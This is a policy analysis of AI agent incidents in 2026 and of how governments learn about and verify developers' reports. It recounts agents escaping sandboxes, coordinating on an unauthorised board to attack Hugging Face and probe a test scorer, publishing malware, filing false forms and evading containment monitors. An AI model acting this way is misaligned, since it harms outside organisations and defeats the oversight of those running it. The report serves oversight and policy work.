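| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | 23 September | Apparently OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July, according to EU officials | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
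| Anthropic model sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models act outside their task in UK AISI's tests | From 25 July | Unclear | 28 July | 4 August | UK AISI |
| OpenAI research model reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI |

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

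KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the attack of 11–13 July, stopped it without help and published an account on 16 July. In it, the company described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours and said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. An official who read the account would have known that an AI agent had probably attacked an American company, but not whose agent it was.

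OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account gives no date. EU officials later said that OpenAI had told them before the public knew. If so, they heard within about a day of OpenAI tracing the attack. The delay of about a week before that occurred because the company did not know what its own models had done.

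Officials who relied on that first announcement still knew rather little. In it, OpenAI said that a combination of models was responsible and that they had been looking for the answers to a test. On 26 August METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published a much fuller account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

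METR also revised the explanation of the agents' motive, concluding that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. This affects what a regulator might ask for, because storing the answers more securely would not stop a model from studying how it will be marked. Unless OpenAI had told them privately, governments waited more than five weeks after the company's announcement to learn how many agents took part, how they had coordinated and what they wanted.

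### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

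The earliest of the incidents dated from April, so nobody at Anthropic had noticed for at least 12 weeks. A misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left test machines connected to the internet without either knowing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either.

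The only outside sign had been a piece of malicious software that a model published on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Nothing suggests that anyone connected the package with a frontier developer's safety test until Anthropic did.

Anthropic's post does not mention telling any government. EU officials said the company had told them before it told the public, which would put the notice between 24 and 30 July.

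Anthropic could tell officials only what it had found, which depended on how much it searched and what it searched for. The July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found a fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Both searches looked for models that had reached the open internet from environments meant to be sealed. The false police tip was a different kind of problem because the model was supposed to be working on live web pages. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

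The company could look back only because it generally keeps the transcripts of its benchmark tests. A developer that had deleted them could not have answered an official's questions about April, even if it wanted to.

### Evidence that agencies already had

In the visa and police cases the government had the evidence in its own files for weeks or months without recognising it.

Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model sent one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and says that nobody compromised its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo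 and Fried, 2026) reports that the department learned what the applications were on 8 October, when Anthropic contacted it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it not to log in to accounts or enter personal data but had not explicitly ruled out submitting forms, according to the Greek news site Reporter.

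The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). An agency is unlikely to spot a developer's test among the incomplete or anonymous forms it receives every day unless the form states that an AI model sent it.

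Anthropic says it briefed the White House on every case that involved an American public body and notified each of those bodies. Its public report of 9 October left out the agencies' names at their request, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying Bloomberg. The public knows about the State Department and the Philadelphia police because both spoke publicly. Other federal, state or local agencies may know of incidents that their fellow agencies have not heard of.

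### Cases that reached the public another way

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Australians on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal without authorisation, according to Fladgate. The agent reportedly got in on 18 June, and the government reportedly heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. It is not clear when OpenAI found out. If it noticed only in early September, its monitoring had failed for more than two months. If it knew in June, it had withheld from the Australian government an intrusion into the government's own website. The two possibilities call for different remedies, and Australian officials would have to rely on OpenAI's records to tell which is true.

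Google's incident happened in May, and the company confirmed it in September, reportedly after press coverage. Meta confirmed a containment failure the same month. No public evidence shows whether any government knew of either incident before the companies confirmed them.

Outside researchers found some of the other incidents. OpenAI has said that its agents interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of American agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider reports that the research laboratory Transluce separately found a crude, failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents that seemed to be linked to OpenAI. Companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters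 report published by CNA.

A public body was the first to notice only one of the incidents in the table, which UK AISI discovered during its own test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the institute's report to 4 August, a week after the discovery.

In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI learned of the problem within minutes because its real-time monitoring of the model raised an alert. Fladgate reports that an automatic kill switch then failed and engineers had to stop the model by hand. OpenAI published an account within five days.

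### Where the time went

The Philadelphia case has the most complete set of dates. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and another nine to tell the police. Philadelphia's police department called the delay unacceptable.

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting, which was the smaller part of the delay. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had covered the tip, Anthropic would have had to report by 1 October instead of 7 October, saving six days out of 81. The 7 October report would have met California's 15-day limit. Most of the delay in the April break-ins also came before discovery, which took at least 12 weeks, and publication followed six days later.

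Short reporting deadlines help when an attack is under way, but governments would have learned of most of these incidents much sooner if the companies had been watching for them. Companies would need a legal duty to monitor, which the reporting laws mostly don't impose.

### The demand of 9 October

The Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa applications within a day. In a statement on 9 October, it told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said this process was "not optional" and called it a critical national security obligation. Officials told Anthropic that they expected full transparency with the public and the affected organisations. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies.

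The statement does not define an incident, specify which office should receive a report, or specify how many hours "immediately" means. Curi and colleagues noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face.

Its legal basis is also unclear. The text cites no statute, but refers to the president's decision to set up the Force and to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, evidently the White House accord of 29 September. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, says the accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to notify regulators. It also says the Force is not a regulator.

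Clayton was more cautious on 17 October, eight days after the statement, when he cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. This suggests that not every company was already required to report.

Companies may comply with the demand anyway, because defying the Force would be risky. The government suspended two of Anthropic's models in June under export-control law, and one of the Force's leaders runs the Federal Trade Commission. The pressure to report an incident is strongest when officials are likely to find out from someone else. It is much weaker when nobody outside the company has noticed, and it can't make a company report incidents the company itself has missed.

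### What has followed

Emil Michael is designing a reporting system for the Force that is meant to cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, Stan reported, citing Bloomberg.

The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The definitions are the most useful part for reporting, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out. A "control incident" occurs when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company, unlike California's, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

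If someone tricks a model into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the resulting actions count as instructed. The visa applications fit the definition well. The April break-ins are harder to classify. Anthropic had told its models to break into a target, had wrongly told them they had no internet access, and had set no limits on where to look. The company regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. But the agencies list exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident, which is quite close to what happened. A developer could defend either reporting such a case or not reporting it.

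The practices also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes, and they set up channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. One difficulty, Hoefer points out, is that a candid report includes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is information a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer would want.

By 12 November the Force was trying to encourage companies to report incidents, but accounts of that day's meeting differ on which companies. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials asked agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for the victims, companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.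 The Reuters account also mentions protecting operators of critical infrastructure who come forward.

If the relief is for victims, it would give officials a source of information that the developer does not control. Hugging Face's report shows how useful a victim's account can be. But the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have reported them. If the relief is for developers, it would address Hoefer's worry about candour, but it might also spare a company the consequences of carelessness.

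Michael told the same meeting that he had made progress on national standards for reporting. According to CNA, officials and the signatories of the accord agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House summary includes no incident-reporting procedure, and none appears to have been published by the time of that meeting.

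### Incidents that never surfaced

The table includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. Incidents that a company missed, or found and kept to itself, would not appear, and nobody knows how many of those there are. In July, KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. By the end of September, Google and Meta had confirmed some too, so their earlier silence had not meant that they had none. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed.

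The reported totals differ too much to be useful. In November, California's Attorney General spoke of 80 known incidents. According to Fladgate, Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Most of those cases may be trivial, but only the companies can tell which ones are.

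Comparisons between developers are just as unreliable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models account for eight of the nine rows in the table. Their models may misbehave more than others, or the two companies may search harder and publish more. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that OpenAI released six further cases in September along with a method for disclosing them. An official who ranked companies by known incidents could penalise those that had searched for them. The Force's warning of 9 October carried a similar risk, since it singled out a company that had come forward, and a developer that had never searched its transcripts would not have received one.

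Some incidents will never appear in any developer's records. Matias and Zhang point to models that people download and run on their own machines, where the developer has no transcripts to search. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released one, governments would have to learn of it from the victims.

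## Who can check what developers report

Companies supplied most of what officials know about the incidents of 2026. Whether a government can check a company's account depends on its legal powers. Some laws let officials punish a false statement, some let them compel documents or testimony, and a few let them enter a company's premises or test its models.

Suppose a developer falsely tells officials that a person reviews every change its models make to its training code. Officials who can only punish false statements will probably do nothing until an employee exposes the lie. Officials who can compel documents can demand the record of changes and the reviewers' names, but they need a reason to ask, and the company may have kept no record. Officials who can test the system can submit a change and see whether anyone reviews it.

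### Who holds which power

| Place | Punish a false statement | Compel documents or testimony | Enter or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General, for large developers' false statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney General, in an investigation or lawsuit | No state body |
| New York (RAISE Act in force from 1 January 2027) | Attorney General | Attorney General, in an investigation or lawsuit | No state body |
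| Illinois | Attorney General, at least under general fraud law | Attorney General, in an investigation or lawsuit | Private auditors, every year from 2028 |
| Washington | Justice Department; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for companies with public investors; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for claims that mislead consumers | FTC, SEC, Justice Department and congressional committees | CAISI and the NSA, with the developer's consent; the FBI, with a search warrant |
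| Brussels | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission can test models |
| London | Data-protection regulator, on personal data only | Data-protection regulator; parliamentary committees can summon witnesses | UK AISI, with the developer's consent |

Only the European Commission has all three kinds of power under legislation written with AI models in mind. But the AI Act does not let it search a developer's offices, and lawyers dispute whether its powers cover a model that never reaches the EU market.

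American officials have broad powers, but they can mostly use them only when they suspect an offence. An FBI agent with a warrant can seize a server, but a judge must first find probable cause of a crime. The Defense Production Act would allow inspections without a suspected crime, but no current order uses it for that.

In Britain, technical expertise and legal powers of inspection belong to different bodies. UK AISI knows how to test models but has no legal right to access them. The data-protection regulator can enter a company's premises, but only to examine how it handles personal data.

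### Auditors in the White House accord and the state laws

No American agency can routinely inspect developers, so most recent American policy relies on private auditors. On 3 December the six signatories of the White House accord agreed on deadlines for carrying it out (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for these controls. Each company will also "aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

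The auditors will therefore start a month before the deadline for the standards they are meant to check. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The White House statement does not name a government office that will receive the auditors' findings.

California has provided for auditors of AI models but has not created any demand for them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a bill, signed by Governor Newsom on 9 September 2026, that gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations". These are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Each must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after the state designates it. If the agency designated the first one on the deadline, no report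 would be due before January 2029.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. An auditor may not take a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which it has a financial interest that could affect its judgement. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General, according to CalMatters' digest of a version of the bill from before it was signed.

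Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* points out. An early version of SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to submit to an audit. If someone sued a developer over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that clause, which would also have made it harder for victims to win.

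Illinois requires developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. These are compliance audits, so they will presumably check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework, and a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access inside the company rather than access for a single test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in September. An embedded evaluator might have watched OpenAI's staff respond when a research model got past its network restriction on 20 September, while a yearly auditor would have read about it months later. But the promises are voluntary, and either company can change the terms or end the arrangement.

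### Who pays the auditor, what it sees and whom it tells

Financial auditors have long had the problem that the companies they examine pay them. AI auditors have a further problem because they also need the company to give them access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, so the pressure he described must come mainly from the need for access, and a rule about fees would not remove it.

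Personal ties between investigators and developers are another concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. People in the field reply that the field has always been small and that former lab staff are well qualified to judge what models can do.

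An auditor checking that a company follows its own framework mostly reads documents and interviews staff. An auditor judging whether the framework is good enough needs access to the models, and probably to the developer's internal tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance. They leave out, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into the software it writes.

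For governments, the most important question may be whom the auditor reports to. If it reports only to the company, officials learn the findings only if the company passes them on, which amounts to relying on a self-report. Under SB 813, the state gets yearly reports, but these cover the verification organisations' work in general. A federal draft from June 2026 went further and would have had verifiers report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the draft.

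### Inquiries after the event

Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can go to court if a company refuses to hand over records or answer its questions. Its job is to stop unfair or deceptive business conduct, so it can more easily ask whether a company's safety claims were true than ask about the company's next training run. The law requires the FTC to keep most of what it collects confidential, so state officials and the public may never see the answers.

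Congress can publish what it finds. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. From January Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A subpoena normally needs the support of a committee's chair or majority, so Hawley will normally need Democratic support to issue one. Democrats have signalled that their own oversight will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. That work may be split among several committees, because some incoming committee leaders oppose a single select panel on AI, which would take work away from their own committees.

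More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to quickly assess the causes of serious AI failures. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what those contacts are willing to share.

Legislators abroad have similar formal powers. An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and documents, and lying to it can be contempt of Parliament. At a hearing on the intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal, members could question OpenAI's staff in Australia, but the logs that would show when the company first noticed the intrusion are presumably in the United States, where the committee cannot enforce a summons.

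All these inquiries begin after something has gone wrong and become known. They can reconstruct events in great detail if the company has kept its records, but they can take years.

### What Anthropic's stock-market listing adds

According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A listed company must describe its main risks to investors, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its regular reports. If it misleads investors about something a reasonable investor would consider important, the SEC and shareholders can sue.

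That standard leaves out much of what a safety regulator would want to know. Damage of $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophe, is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at listing. A smaller event can still be material if it threatens the company's reputation or its ability to sell a model, but the company is the first to judge this, and it could reasonably conclude that investors did not need to know about a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

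The theft of model weights could fall under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023. A listed company must disclose a material breach of its own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger security or public safety. Unlike SB 53, the rule applies even if no one is hurt. It fits the theft of Anthropic's weights much better than a break-in at another company by an Anthropic model, because it concerns the listed company's own systems.

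Listing on a stock exchange also brings a company's employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff who report suspected securities fraud. An Anthropic engineer who believes the company has misled investors about a safety problem can now report it with federal legal protection.

A stock market listing may not lead a company to disclose much. Google's parent company has been listed for years, yet Google's containment failure in May became public only in September, reportedly after press coverage.

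### The federal bills and California's recommendations

Three federal proposals and a set of recommendations in California would give officials more power to check what developers report. Hashim and colleagues compare the federal proposals, which would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | How the government could stop one | Status in early December 2026 |
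|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order a halt | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Private verification organisations | No release without approval | Newly introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Private verification organisations with a federal licence | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | July version before House committees; revised version outlined in November |
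| California's recommendations | Private verification organisations with a state licence | Emergency shutdown order, subject to court review | Needs legislation |

The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most information. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before any release, so officials would also see models that were never released. The act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight over AI research. Representative Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the act, including routine testing, would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the power to issue emergency orders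 would begin almost at once.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a company that kept its best model for itself might never need to apply.

FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, under the July version one private verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is good enough, and an auditor would certify that the company follows it. Illinois appears to require only a check on compliance.

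The July version would also have closed the largest gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. Companies would have had to report stolen weights and loss of control whether or not anyone was hurt, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would have received the reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that companies would have had 72 hours to file and that the government would have published a register of large developers.

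A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This definition would probably exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, because that attack began inside a test.

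Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would require AI companies to hold a public charter to operate. High-risk systems would have to pass government tests and get federal approval before release. Executives would have to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The threat of prosecution would make executives think hard before signing, but officials would still need government tests or another source to discover that a certification was wrong.

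California's recommendations came from a state agency working with four outside experts. The state would set the standards, and independent organisations would test models at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these organisations would give regulators unredacted findings. The state might also choose which organisation examines each company. That would do more than any rule on fees to address the pressure Saurous described.

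Other recommendations would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would require them to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. No law now in force in the United States requires that disclosure, which would show how far a company relies on its models to build the next ones.

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the Legislature from January. The federal bills are less likely to advance soon, because they lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January.

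### Objections to outside checking

Every outsider with access to an unreleased model is one more person a spy could recruit. Testing by outsiders has also caused incidents. The April break-ins by Anthropic's models followed a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, and UK AISI's tests let agents loose on the internet. Having evaluators work on the developer's machines reduces the risk of theft, which is an argument for embedding them. California's plan to send unredacted findings to the state carries more risk, because the state's files would list the weaknesses of every leading model. Officials could read the most sensitive parts at the company instead.

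Industry has complained about the cost and data sharing that the June federal draft would require, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public money is also a concern. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an early version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget. But the companies at issue are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so it would be hard to argue that they could not afford an audit, and fees could cover the registry's cost.

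The more serious objection is capture, in which the companies come to control those who check them. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in November that many safety groups had privately agreed with a statement criticising Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. He named none of them, so his claim is hard to check, but it is consistent with what Saurous told the Senate. Companies may also welcome rules that burden their rivals. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said that many of the companies' safety views are sincere but that cheaper competitors threaten their business.

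The proposals include some safeguards for auditors' independence. California's panel would let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, and FRONTIER's July version called for annual reports from Congress's audit office on whether auditors remain independent of the industry. These measures would detect formal conflicts of interest more easily than an auditor's reluctance to offend the companies that grant it access.

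Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology questions whether auditing achieves much by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her point applies fully to the White House accord, which sets no penalty for a bad audit, but less to the SAFE AI Act, under which a bad result could stop a release. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and to let the government write the standards.

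There is no agreed standard yet for a competent AI audit. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a registry was premature for that reason and would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings. Supporters can answer that standards develop through use and that SB 813 requires working groups to help identify them. Until standards exist, officials will find an auditor's certificate hard to interpret.

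The shortage of experts affects governments as much as auditors. Policy Gradients argues that licensed private verifiers have more capacity than a government office could build. This is probably true today, given CAISI's budget and the departure of two directors within a year. But someone in government still has to license the verifiers, read their reports and decide when to intervene. Another LessWrong post complains in its title that "The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office".

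The people who can do this work also move between the institutions involved. Ziosi helped to write the Carnegie Endowment's report about checking companies' claims under SB 53. Of the people who worked on it, one has since joined Cal OES, a state agency. Another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI, both of which the state will be checking.

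## Training runs and internal deployment: what remains unseen

An auditor or a committee can check a fact only after someone has thought to ask about it. Few outsiders know enough about how developers train models and use them internally to ask. No government appears to receive any of the following routinely:

- the start date and purpose of a training run, unless the developer means to sell the model in Europe;
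- the experiments a developer carries out between its large runs, including the failures;
- a list of the models it has never released;
- the number of people who may use an internal model, and what they may do with it;
- the share of its computing that goes to each project;
- the share of its research that AI systems do.

California's summaries of internal-use risk may touch on some of these, but only where the company's own assessments do.

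The companies do keep such records. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes long extracts from its findings. Anthropic showed METR how much training compute went to each area of work, how unreleased models scored on tests, how much the company spent running AI agents, and what models had contributed to research on their own. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though not on the most sensitive subjects. No government has publicly reported seeing as much of a developer's research.

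### How much research the models do

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also said it had 30,000 agents running at once. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two leading labs had disclosed in the same week that AI was increasingly building its next version.

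In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR tried to estimate how much Anthropic's AI development had sped up. It used an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

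Infobae reports that METR guessed AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration and stressed how uncertain the number was. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An official who watched only Anthropic's chips and electricity would therefore have missed the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff mostly described AI as assisting their research rather than doing research independently. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

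METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its conclusions depended on it, but it could not publish the evidence, so a government official who reads the public version has to trust METR's judgement.

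The public version still disclosed models that outsiders could not reliably count. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it gave code names for three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. It also mentioned an unreleased model from 2022, four years earlier.

### What outside reviewers have found

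METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic publishes about the risk that AI will automate research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not support the company's claim of very low risk. The staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the claim, because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do this kind of research in key fields.

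The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ETV Bharat, METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

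If METR is correct, a California official who relied on these two reports would have had roughly the right view of the overall risk. The official would not have known how weak the first argument was, or that Anthropic might have reached a threshold it had set for itself. Each correction took about three months, and Anthropic finished two more training runs while METR worked on the second correction.

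OpenAI published evidence on research acceleration in the third week of November. Hashim and colleagues called it similar to the Anthropic findings but less alarming. There is no public sign that an outsider checked it. METR is now doing two assessments at OpenAI, but they cover alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Officials comparing research acceleration at the two companies would have a partly checked figure from Anthropic and an apparently unchecked one from OpenAI.

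The widest outside check, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), gave METR access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR published it in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

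Much of the published checking therefore comes from METR, which depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its internal models

OpenAI's accounts of its pauses show how late outsiders can learn about internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got round restrictions meant to contain it, behaviour that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sessions and not only single actions, and then restored limited access. Staff had been using the model again for several weeks when OpenAI published the account.

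Outsiders had already seen some of the model's work because, during one test, the model posted it on a public software site, although OpenAI had told the model to post only on the company's Slack. Competitors in a public contest used the posted method before OpenAI could withdraw it. But an official could not have learned from the post alone what permissions the model had inside OpenAI.

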